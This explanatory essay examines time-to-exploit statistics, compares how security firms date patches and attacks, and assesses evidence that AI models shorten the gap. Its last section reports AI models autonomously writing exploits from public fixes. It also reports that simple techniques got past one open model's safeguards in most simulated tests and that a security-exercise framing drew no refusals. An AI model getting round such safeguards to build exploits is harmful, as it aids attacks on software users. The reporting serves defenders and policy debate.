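# Time-to-exploit data and what it implies for publishing vulnerability details

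## What time-to-exploit measures

Time-to-exploit (TTE) is the time from when a software flaw is patched or made public to when attackers first use it. It is negative if the attack came first. Security companies publish it as a yearly average. People cite it in arguments about how quickly organisations must install updates and how much technical detail researchers should publish about the flaws they find.

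Published averages differ widely. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, reports a mean of "an estimated -7 days" for 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). VulnCheck, a company that keeps a catalogue of flaws with evidence of real attacks, found the timing "highly consistent" between 2024 and 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*). A third company, Flashpoint, put the figure at 44 days for 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*. These findings could all be correct, because the companies do not all start and stop the clock at the same events or average over the same sets of flaws. Following one flaw from discovery to repair shows why those differences matter so much.

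### The life of a flaw

A flaw in a file-transfer server that a few thousand companies run might go unnoticed for years after a programmer introduces it, until a security researcher finds that a malformed request lets an outsider run commands on the machine. The researcher would usually then follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately and giving the vendor a fixed period to fix it before the details become public. That period is commonly 90 days, which Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* calls "industry-standard". If the vendor misses the deadline, the researcher may publish the details before a patch exists.

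During the wait, someone reserves a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, the standard identifier for the flaw. The CVE entry can stay empty for a while. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of the most severe flaws, reports an average of about 33 days between reservation and publication in 2024.

On patch day, the vendor releases a fixed version together with an advisory, a short notice that lists the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. Ideally the CVE record, the public entry under the reserved number, appears the same day, but often it doesn't. In open-source software, anyone can read the repaired code as soon as the developers commit it, and *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a study of such software in which the median gap between patch and disclosure was 36 days. The CVE record can also appear years after a flaw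 becomes public. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026), a critique of the website of that name by someone who works on Flashpoint's vulnerability database, gives the example of CVE-1999-0145, which covers a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983.

Technical details, meaning anything beyond the advisory and the patch, may follow. A root-cause analysis explains which piece of code is wrong and why. A proof of concept (PoC) is code, or a list of steps, that shows someone can trigger the flaw. A PoC may only crash the server, and its existence is not evidence of an attack. An exploit that reliably takes over real machines in many configurations needs further work. According to Jericho, that work has taken people weeks in the hardest cases. AI may now shorten it.

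Mandiant calls a flaw a zero-day if the first attack comes before a patch exists, and an n-day if it comes after (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). Both definitions depend on the patch rather than the announcement. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and VulnCheck each keep a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), and add a flaw when evidence of an attack reaches them.

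The last event, installation of the fix, is the one that protects users, and it is slow. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for flaws already known to be under attack. TTE doesn't measure this stage or any attack after the first. In 2025 at least two groups of attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the patch, and three more used it afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. That flaw enters a TTE average as a single negative number. The three later groups don't change that number, although only they could have learned something from the patch.

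### What someone can publish or hold back

"Publishing the details" of a vulnerability can mean releasing any of several things, and vendors and researchers can release them at different times. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* treats the CVE entry, the proof of concept, the working exploit and the news of an attack as distinct stages, with risk in the gaps between them.

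The advisory and the CVE record are the least detailed layer of disclosure. Defenders learn from them what to update, and attackers learn roughly where to look. The patch is a separate layer, though people tend to forget that it contains information. In patch comparison, an attacker compares the old and new versions of a program, finds the function that changed and infers which check was missing. A vendor who ships a fix and says nothing more therefore makes the flaw harder to work out but does not keep it secret.

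A root-cause analysis saves both attackers and defenders the work of finding a vulnerability's cause. Defenders can use it to write detection rules or check that the fix is complete. A proof of concept (PoC) also lets either side test a live machine. A finished exploit leaves an attacker with little to do except pick targets.

Someone can disclose that attacks are happening, when they began, and what traces they leave without explaining how the flaw works. Jericho wants CISA to publish the date of first exploitation whenever it knows it, arguing that this helps defenders and gives attackers nothing.

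### Where the clock starts and stops

TTE is one date subtracted from another. A later start makes the result smaller, and a later end makes it larger.

The measured time to exploit (TTE) depends on which date starts the count. The patch date suits the question of whether defenders had any chance to protect themselves. Counting from the patch gives a smaller number than counting from the first public notice if the flaw was public before a fix existed, and a larger one if the fix was released quietly before the notice, as often happens in open source. The publication date of the CVE record is the easiest to obtain, and Garrity uses it as a proxy for the day defenders become aware of a flaw. A late record shortens TTE and can make it negative. In an invented example, a vendor releases a patch and advisory on 1 March, attackers strike on 4 March and the CVE record appears on 10 March. TTE is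 3 days counted from the patch but −6 days counted from the record, which makes an n-day look like a zero-day.

The Zero Day Clock, a public website that charts exploitation data, labels a flaw a "zero-day" if its catalogue listing came on or before the day of its CVE record, without considering the patch. For 2024, Jericho found 320 zero-days on an earlier version of the site and 89 in Flashpoint's database. Garrity warns that, in VulnCheck's own figures, not every flaw attacked on the day of its CVE record is a zero-day.

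The end date of TTE is less reliable than the start date. Ideally it would be the date of the first attack, but the first attack anyone observes may come later, which makes TTE too long. Most datasets don't have even that observation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the exploitation dates of 3,756 flaws back to their origin. For 2,401 of them, the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 dates rested on first-hand observation, nearly all of it by honeypots, decoy machines that defenders put online to attract attacks. A listing date can be years too late if the flaw was part of a backlog added in bulk. Of the dates in the study, 1,041 fell on days when this happened, such as the launch of CISA's catalogue in November 2021, when 287 flaws were added at once.

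A third possible end point is the first public PoC, which may appear months before any attack or long after one, so using it can make the measured time shorter or longer. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a public PoC on record for only 36.4% of their attacked flaws. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reported that Mandiant's analysts saw no consistent correlation between the release of an exploit and the start of attacks among flaws from 2023. Confusing the two events can badly distort the results. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first run, one data feed had recorded publications of exploit code as attacks, and these made up 40% of all the exploitation dates. After they corrected the feed, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86.

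Mayoral-Vilches shows what the choice does to an average. For flaws published in 2018, the mean is 3.9 years if the clock stops at a listing in the European Union's catalogue and 2.3 years if it stops at the first public exploit. (The second dataset also draws on more sources, so the dating rule may not explain the whole difference.)

Dates recorded without a time of day cause smaller distortions. When an attack and a patch share a date, the dates don't show which came first, and software that treats a date without a time as midnight may calculate a negative time-to-exploit. An earlier version of the Zero Day Clock listed this among its limitations.

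### How an average falls below zero

When TTE is measured from the patch date, zero-days add negative numbers to the average and n-days add positive ones. The average therefore depends on the proportion of each, as well as on how fast attackers and vendors work. The following example is invented.

Mean time-to-exploit can fall even when attackers take just as long to exploit patched flaws. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, six of them 10 days before the patch and four 30 days after it. The mean is (6 × −10 + 4 × 30) ÷ 10 = +6 days. If they exploit eight of ten flaws 10 days before the patch the next year, and two 30 days after it, the mean is (8 × −10 + 2 × 30) ÷ 10 = −2 days. The mean fell by eight days only because the share of zero-days, flaws exploited before they are patched, rose. If *s* is that share, the mean in this example is 30 − 40*s*, which is negative when *s* is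 above 75%.

Other changes could produce a similar drop. If investigators get better at tracing old break-ins and date the first year's six zero-day attacks to 30 days before the patch instead of 10, the mean becomes −6 days even though attackers are no faster. If the zero-days stay at 10 days before the patch but attackers get faster and exploit all four n-days on the day of the patch, the mean is also −6 days. Exploiting n-days faster can't lower it further, because an n-day by definition never contributes less than zero, so only zero-days can make an average negative.

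Kutscher describes the fall to −7 days as an "acceleration". Attackers may be getting faster, but a larger share of zero-days or better forensics could also lower the number. The cause matters to anyone deciding what to publish after a patch, because details published then cannot have helped an attacker who had already struck. For this reason, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report positive and negative intervals separately instead of averaging them together.

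### Means, medians and unfinished years

The mean is the sum divided by the count, so a few flaws that attackers first exploit years later can raise it sharply. They barely affect the median, the middle value. A study by Householder and colleagues, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, found that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to public exploit code was 2 days and the mean 91. For a different measure, the time until a flaw enters CISA's catalogue, Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows the median falling from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 to 28.5. The median can also hide changes. In the invented example, it stays at −10 days in both years even though the number of zero-days rises from six to eight.

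Recent years also look fast because their flaws have been observed for less time. By July 2026, the data for a flaw published that January can include only attacks that came within six months, so the 2026 average contains the quick cases and none of the slow ones. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, marks such groups of flaws as "not yet fully matured". One remedy is to give every year's flaws the same observation period. The Zero Day Clock does this in its comparison of severity ratings by counting only attacks within 90 days of publication, though this leaves out all later attacks.

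Older years have the opposite problem and look too slow. CISA's catalogue opened only in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers used within days in 2018 could not be listed for another three years, and a measure based on listing dates counts it as very slow to be exploited. If older years look slow and recent ones look fast, the average falls even if attackers behave the same way throughout. Jericho thinks this explains much of the Zero Day Clock's best-known chart, on which the average fell from 2.3 years to 1.6 days, and writes that it "shows more of a data skew than anything else". Jericho admits that no one can prove that claim without the site's raw data.

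VulnCheck largely avoids the unfinished-year problem because it groups flaws by the year in which evidence of an attack first appeared, however old the flaw. The choice of year also changes the median a lot. Garrity's 2025 median on this basis is 120 days, whereas the Zero Day Clock data that Mayoral-Vilches reproduces, which group flaws by year of disclosure, give a median of zero. A weakness of VulnCheck's method is that the median depends on the mix of old and new flaws. If vendors and researchers publish far more new flaws than before, and attackers use some of them, the median can fall even if no attacker has become quicker.

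## What exploitation records show

### Mandiant's series

Mandiant's average time-to-exploit has fallen in every period for which the company has published a figure. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary of a later Mandiant study of 246 flaws, gives a mean of 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. Help Net Security gives 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. Citing M-Trends 2026, Mandiant's annual report on attacks, it also gives a mean of −1 day for 2024 and an estimate of −7 days for 2025.

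The samples behind these figures are small, and Mandiant didn't always choose them the same way. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, analysed 60 flaws that attackers had exploited, or that had received a CVE number, between early 2018 and the third quarter of 2019. The sample could therefore include very old flaws such as CVE-2010-1871, which attackers first used in 2019, many years after its patch. A single nine-year delay adds about 55 days to a mean over 60 flaws (9 × 365 ÷ 60), which would account for most of the 63-day figure. *Think Fast* gives no mean, so it isn't clear whether that figure includes such cases.

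*How Low Can You Go?*, an October 2024 study by Mandiant analysts Casey Charrier and Robert Weiner, includes only flaws disclosed in 2023, so no delay in it could be longer than about 22 months. Of its 138 flaws, attackers used 97 as zero-days and 41 as n-days, according to matthewnichols. When a source gave only a vague date for the first attack, such as "Q2 2023", Charrier and Weiner assumed the latest plausible day. This could only make their mean delay too high, so it can't explain why the mean is low.

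A bigger problem is that the 5-day mean excludes 15 of the 138 flaws as outliers. *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, on prog.world, puts the mean at 47 days with them included, which is higher than Mandiant's figure for any period since 2020. The article describes the 15 as flaws that attackers took unusually long to exploit, but the numbers don't fit that description. The 15 would have to average about 390 days to raise the mean from 5 days to 47, yet the article says only two exceeded six months. Perhaps most of them were zero-days that attackers had used long before the patch, and Mandiant entered that period as a positive number. The drop from 32 days to 5 is hard to interpret without knowing whether Mandiant removed outliers from the earlier years by the same rule.

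The n-days in these samples show little sign that attacks in the first weeks after a patch have become faster. Attackers exploited 29% of the 2023 n-days within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine. (Sources disagree on the share exploited within a day, with CPO Magazine giving 12% and prog.world 5%.) The 2018–19 figures are similar. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers first exploited 42% of the flaws in their sample after the patch, with 12% of the whole sample exploited within a week, another 15% within a month and the rest later. This works out to 29% of the n-days within a week and 64% within a month. There were only 41 n-days in the 2023 sample and about 25 in the 2018–19 sample, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

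The number of slow cases did fall. CPO Magazine reports that in earlier years attackers took more than six months to exploit at least a quarter of the exploited flaws, compared with only two n-days in 2023. Part of that difference could be due to the shorter observation period, since flaws disclosed in late 2023 had been public for less than a year when the study appeared.

The share of zero-days also rose, from 58% in 2018–19 to 62% in 2021–22 and 70% in 2023, which lowers the mean time-to-exploit even if no attacker works faster. In 2025 the three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in its investigations were all zero-days, in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. Oracle customers received extortion emails in September, and Mandiant then found evidence of successful attacks dating from August. Without an investigation, the recorded date of the first attack could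 have been weeks later.

Kutscher takes the mean time-to-exploit of −7 days to mean that attackers now "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch exists. That's a fair description of 2025, but it also fits 2018–19, when the mean was 63 days and attackers exploited most of the flaws in Mandiant's sample before the patch.

### Figures wrongly credited to Mandiant

Some sources attribute two other figures to M-Trends 2026. According to Claw Times, for example, the report found that the time to a working exploit fell from over 700 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025, and that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure.

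The 28.3% figure comes from VulnCheck's *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* (Garrity, 2025) and is based on 159 flaws whose exploitation first became public in the first quarter of 2025. It is a share of exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added one exploited flaw to its catalogue for about every 70 new CVE records, so the version in Claw Times is wrong by a very large factor.

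The 44-day figure appears to be Flashpoint's. It can't be Mandiant's figure for 2025, which is negative. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *From 745 days to 44* gives Flashpoint's averages as 745 days in 2020, then 518, 405, 296, 115 and 44 in 2025. Such a steep fall is suspicious. If Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, much of the fall may only reflect the shorter time that recent flaws have been observed.

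### VulnCheck's counts

VulnCheck has a larger sample and counts from the day a flaw's CVE record is published. Of the flaws it added in 2024, 23.6% had evidence of exploitation on or before that day. The share rose to 32.1% of 432 flaws in the first half of 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Third of Exploited Vulnerabilities Weaponized Within a Day of Disclosure* concluded that attackers were "becoming faster". For the whole of 2025, however, the share was about 29% of 884 flaws, according to Project Awesome's *State Of Exploitation*, which implies roughly 26% for July to December. Garrity reports that it was 23.4% of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024.

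The median nevertheless fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, and Garrity writes that flaws are reaching the catalogue "much faster overall". But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The drop in the median must therefore have come from flaws that had been public for more than a month.

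It also doesn't take many flaws to produce it. If each half of 2025 had about 194 early cases, they made up 44% of the year's 884 entries. The halfway point came at 120 days, which leaves only about 27 flaws per half-year between day 31 and day 120. In the first half of 2026, about 48 flaws fell between day 31 and day 80. Twenty or so extra flaws of that age, out of 495, are enough to account for the fall. (This is rough, because VulnCheck groups the early cases by publication date and the median by the date of the evidence.)

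In principle, the surge in new CVE records could easily have lowered the median by itself. VulnCheck counted 45% more new records in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Suppose attackers exploit a fixed proportion of flaws at each age, so that 45% more new flaws lead to 45% more early exploitation. An average half of 2025 had about 442 exploited flaws: 194 within 31 days, 27 between then and day 120, and 221 later. Multiplying the first two groups by 1.45 and leaving the third unchanged gives 281, 39 and 221, or 541 in total. The middle flaw, the 271st, is now in the first group, so the median would drop from 120 days to 31 days or less even if attackers hadn't changed their behaviour.

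But the early count stayed near 200 instead of rising to 281, and the total grew by 10% over the previous six months. Attackers, or the people who detect them, did not keep pace with the new records. The surge may still have supplied the extra flaws aged one to three months, but we can't tell from VulnCheck's totals whether the cause was the surge or faster attacks. A change in who reports exploitation could also have added flaws of that age. Content management systems, the software that runs many websites, made up a third of the entries in the first half of 2026, a larger share than in the past, and many of those entries were WordPress plugins. Patchstack, which issues CVE numbers for such plugins, was the first to report exploitation for 70 of the 495 flaws.

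### Two readings of CISA's catalogue

Rapid7, another security company, reports a collapse in the time defenders have. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) cites the median time from publication to CISA listing, which fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) also used CISA's catalogue, but found a median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. CISA listed 24–30% of each year's flaws on or before the day of the CVE record, also with no trend.

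The main difference is that Lbath and colleagues count a flaw only if CISA listed it within 90 days of its CVE record. They use only records with at least 104 days of follow-up, so every flaw had the same 90 days to qualify, including those from 2026, for which the data stop in mid-July.

Rapid7's figures must include flaws that took more than 90 days to be listed. If half the flaws in 2024 took at most 8.5 days and none took more than 90, the mean could not exceed about 49 days, but Rapid7 reports 61. The older year has had longer to collect late listings, so some of the fall in the median from 8.5 to 5.0 days would appear even if CISA and the attackers worked at a constant speed. The flat result of Lbath and colleagues suggests that this effect may account for most of the fall.

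Rapid7's earlier work is another reason for doubt. Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 notable flaws and attacks from 2022 and found a median time to exploitation of one day. If that sample were comparable, attackers would have become slower by 2024. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) says that the number of exploited flaws scoring 7 or more on the standard 10-point severity scale grew from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025. But in the 2023 report, attackers had exploited 28 of the 50 flaws (56%) within a week of disclosure. The two reports use different criteria, but 7 is very unlikely to be close to a full count for 2022. Some of the growth since then probably comes from better records.

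The 90-day cut-off excludes every case that took longer, so the analysis can't detect a change among those cases. It can also make attacks appear to be slowing when they are speeding up. If attackers who used to need 200 days now needed 60, those flaws would enter the sample among its slower cases and raise the median. Lbath and colleagues' result is good evidence that the quick attacks haven't become quicker to reach the catalogue, but we can infer little from it about slower attacks.

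Public exploit code did not appear earlier either. Lbath and colleagues looked for the first exploit for each flaw in Exploit-DB and Metasploit, two public collections, and in code repositories on GitHub. The median delay after the CVE record was 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Exploit writers may be taking longer to get to each flaw because there are more flaws to work through. In the first ten months of 2026, 89,749 new CVE records appeared, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

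They also measured how fast vendors produce fixes, which affects any TTE measured from the patch. If vendors slow down, attackers have longer to use unpatched flaws and the average falls. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors, the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. (The latest quarter's median is 148 days, but it includes only 28 fixed cases.) So slower repair of privately reported flaws doesn't explain Mandiant's negative averages. Vendors may well handle flaws already under attack differently, but this sample isn't enough to tell.

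### An audit of the public dates

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy asked whether open records are enough to calculate the time between attack and patch. On 3 November 2026, their database had evidence of exploitation for 3,758 flaws, but dated evidence of a patch for only 590 of them, or 15.7%. Red Hat and Microsoft supplied 532 of those patch dates. Red Hat mostly packages software that other people write, so its fix can come months after the original one. The exploitation dates are also unreliable, since most are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw.

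They then set aside 135 flaws with exploitation dates from bulk listings or imports and 89 for which the order of two same-day events was unclear. In 307 of the remaining 366, the patch came before the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 188 days. In the other 59, it came afterwards, by a median of 7.6 days. These dates undercount zero-days, because a catalogue may list a flaw only after the patch even if attackers used it earlier, which makes it look like an n-day. Going by the dates alone, 16% of the flaws were zero-days, compared with Mandiant's 70% for 2023.

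Small mistakes in the source data had large effects. The feed that had recorded exploit code as attacks supplied 40% of the exploitation dates in the first measurement, and correcting it cut the median delay for flaws patched after exploitation from 39.5 days to 10.6. Another catalogue had copied the CVE publication time into the listing date of 375 entries. Treating those as real listing dates would have raised the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 69 to 157, most of them by a fraction of a second. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could find these errors because they kept a link from every date to its source. Outsiders can't check an average this way unless its publisher releases the dates.

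### Which disagreements are real

| Source | Population | Clock | Result | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, as reported by Help Net Security | Exploited flaws that Mandiant tracks (138 for 2023) | Patch to first known attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–19, estimated −7 in 2025 | Falling |
| Flashpoint, as reported by Black Hat Middle East and Africa | Exploited flaws | Disclosure to first observed attack | Mean of 745 days in 2020, 44 in 2025 | Falling steeply |
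| VulnCheck, as reported by Garrity | 884 exploited flaws in 2025, 495 in the first half of 2026 | CVE record to first evidence of attack | 29%, then 23.4%, on or before the record; median of 120, then 80 days | Share up in 2025 and back down; median falling |
| Rapid7 | Severe flaws in CISA's catalogue | CVE record to CISA listing | Median of 8.5 days in 2024, 5.0 in 2025 | Falling |
| Lbath and colleagues | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | CVE record to CISA listing | Median of 2–5 days every year, 2022–26 | None |
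| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 3,758 exploited flaws, 366 with usable dates | Evidence of attack to evidence of patch | Patch first in 307, attack first in 59 | Single snapshot |

Rapid7 and Lbath and colleagues use the same catalogue, but their results seem to conflict because their methods differ. How they treat late listings could explain most of the difference. The same problem probably explains much of the steep fall in Flashpoint's figures.

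The findings of Mandiant and of Lbath and colleagues could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose attackers use a flaw for two months before the patch, and CISA lists it the day after the patch and the CVE record appear. Mandiant would count about −60 days, while Lbath and colleagues would count +1. If attackers used a similar flaw the next year for four months before its patch, Mandiant's number would double, but Lbath and colleagues would still count +1. Listing dates therefore can't show whether zero-day attacks are starting earlier.

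The datasets differ on whether zero-days make up a growing share of exploited flaws. Mandiant's share rose up to 2023, and its averages since then are consistent with a further rise. The share that CISA listed by the day of the CVE record has stayed flat since 2022, and VulnCheck's has returned to its 2024 level. These sources time exploitation differently, and they also cover different attacks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations of targeted attacks, some of them by espionage groups that rely on zero-days, whereas much of the recent growth in VulnCheck's data comes from website software. Zero-days could be a growing share of the flaws exploited in targeted attacks but not of those exploited in website software.

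Estimates differ less on how fast attackers move once a flaw is public. Mandiant's n-days from 2018–19 and 2023, VulnCheck's count of early cases and the medians of Lbath and colleagues all suggest roughly the same pace in the first month. The best evidence of a recent change is VulnCheck's falling median, which comes from flaws first exploited at least a month after they became public.

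## How far AI is shortening the gap

AI can shorten time-to-exploit only if models can turn public information about a flaw into a working exploit, attackers use models that way, and they do it often enough to change the averages. There is strong evidence that models can do this and some evidence, mostly from 2026, that attackers use them this way. There is almost no evidence that this has changed the averages.

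### What models can do with public information

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reports that in 2024 a GPT-4 agent built by Fang and colleagues exploited 87% of 15 flaws when given their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. A larger test the following year produced much lower figures. *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 100 flaws from 2017 to 2024 in open-source web software. The researchers spent more than 600 hours setting up vulnerable copies of the applications, then asked the models to write a PoC for each flaw, varying how much information they provided.

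| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the full files that the patch changed | 21% | 34% |
| Relevant functions from the rest of the program as well | 38% | 54% |
| Step-by-step prompts, worked examples and feedback as well | 68% | 72% |

In the first three rows, each model tried every flaw three times, and Zhao and colleagues counted a success only if all three PoCs worked. An attacker needs only one that works, so these rates understate the risk. In the fourth row, the researchers did part of the job themselves, tracing by hand how a request travels from a public page to the faulty code. This was the information most often missing when the models failed, including in 86.4% of DeepSeek-R1's failures. A current agent with a copy of the source code can look for that path itself,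 so the low rates in the first three rows are a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

The eight descriptions that sufficed by themselves were unusually informative. Three explained how to exploit the flaw, and the other five clearly identified its cause, such as the component and parameter at fault. Adding the patch raised the success rate by 5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Zhao and colleagues measured how often the models succeeded, not how quickly. A PoC that works on a local copy of a web application also needs further work before it can be used in an attack.

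Browsers are much harder targets, and a test in autumn 2026 came closer to a real attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments by the research organisation Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, and labels them as ordinary improvements. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 a Firefox release, some simple tools and everything public up to the release date, and told it to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet. The model then worked without help.

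The model succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each time, it produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The model had up to 48 hours per release, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Building the test environment and running preliminary trials brought the total for Firefox to more than $100,000, though an attacker wouldn't necessarily need to repeat all of that work.

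Similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost roughly another $100,000 and all failed. Ament and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this, because better prompts or a stronger model might have succeeded. The six-out-of-six result for Firefox counts releases rather than attempts, so we can't tell from it how often a single run fails. The attacks on the most recent Firefox releases also all relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October, because the public fix gave the model a way in but wasn't enough to get the file.

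Withholding source code offers less protection than it once did. Ament and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Anthropic's AI model Mythos worked out fixes from Windows programs, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could also build complete exploits autonomously, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also met no refusals when they presented their task as a security exercise. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that the gap between downloadable and closed models was narrowing. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier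 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading downloadable models perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The Firefox test also makes a negative TTE harder to interpret. If an attacker reads a fix in Mozilla's source code and exploits the flaw before Mozilla ships the fix to users, an analyst would probably record a zero-day with a negative TTE, even though the attacker learned about the flaw from the fix. A rise in zero-days could therefore come partly from attackers reading public fixes faster. Using TTE figures alone, analysts can't distinguish these cases from flaws that attackers discovered themselves.

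### Madhavapeddy's ten minutes

Anil Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw that let outsiders request files they shouldn't be able to reach. Another user had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Before studying the patch in detail, Madhavapeddy pointed his own AI agents at the affected code and told them roughly what kind of problem to look for. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent wrote a working exploit for a local server in under a minute. He then opened a public request to merge the fix. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving probes that matched the flaw.

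Madhavapeddy concludes that a "rumour" of a bug is now enough, and that attackers could have used this one well before the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, repeated this as a general rule about AI agents. The case shows that this can happen, at least for a fairly simple flaw when the searcher knows which library to search. Madhavapeddy knew the library from the private report, but an outsider with only a rumour might not know it.

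A single case doesn't show how often a hint is enough, and people are more likely to write up a striking success than a search that found nothing. The probes are even weaker evidence. Scanners have sent this kind of request to websites for many years, so we'd need a count from the days before the public fix to know whether it prompted the probes. Even if it did, an ordinary script could have sent them.

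Madhavapeddy also lists two flaws that attackers tried to exploit within hours of publication: one in the programming tool marimo after 9 hours, with no public PoC, and one in the AI tool Langflow after 20 hours. Speed alone isn't a sign of AI, since Rapid7 had already found a median gap of one day among the notable flaws it selected from 2022.

### What attackers are doing

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has the most relevant counts. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the monthly averages, which rose from 10.5 to 18 for exploited flaws and from 8 to 11 for zero-days.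 Google Threat Intelligence Group defines zero-days by the patch date, as Mandiant does, so the remaining exploited flaws should be n-days, which rose from about 2.5 to about 7 a month. Because the published averages are rounded, the true increase in n-days could be anywhere from twofold to about 3.5-fold.

This is what we'd expect if AI were making patches easier to exploit, but the number of new flaws also rose. Google saw attacks on about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, which implies about 7,600 disclosures a month. Lbath and colleagues' counts for 2025 imply about 4,000 a month. If attackers had kept exploiting the same proportion of new flaws, the number of n-days would have risen from 2.5 a month to almost 5. The remaining increase of about two a month could be due to AI, better detection or a difference between the two sets of counts.

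Some of the increase in disclosures is due to AI, since researchers use it to find flaws. So AI may be adding to the number of n-days even where attackers don't use it.

An increase in exploited n-days doesn't mean attackers are exploiting them faster, either. The change in Google's counts would raise a Mandiant-style average, because zero-days fell from about 76% of exploited flaws to 61%. In the invented example from earlier, where zero-days come 10 days before the patch and n-days 30 days after it, that shift alone would raise the mean from about 0 to nearly +6 days. If AI mainly helps attackers exploit patched flaws they would otherwise have ignored, defenders could face many more attacks while the average appears to improve.

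Google's researchers are cautious about the cause, writing that "it is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible or efficient" to analyse patches and PoCs with AI than to look for new zero-days. The study's summary makes the stronger claim that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. The counts measure a change in how much exploitation Google sees, but not which attackers used AI.

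In the study's main example, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, CVE-2026-1731. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. Google's account doesn't establish that any of the six groups used AI to exploit the flaw, so the example doesn't show how far AI is shortening the gap. Four days is also unremarkable for a flaw of this kind, since attackers exploited 29% of Mandiant's n-days from 2023 within a week.

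Google's other reports provide more direct evidence. In May 2026 the company described a zero-day exploit, which it believed criminals had developed with AI, that bypassed two-factor authentication in a web administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) lists the signs in the code, including an invented severity score and explanatory comments of a kind common in training data. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, though Google has "high confidence" that AI helped with both. The criminals planned a mass attack, but mistakes in their implementation probably interfered with it, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented it. Because the flaw had no patch,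 the case doesn't show AI shortening the time from patch to attack.

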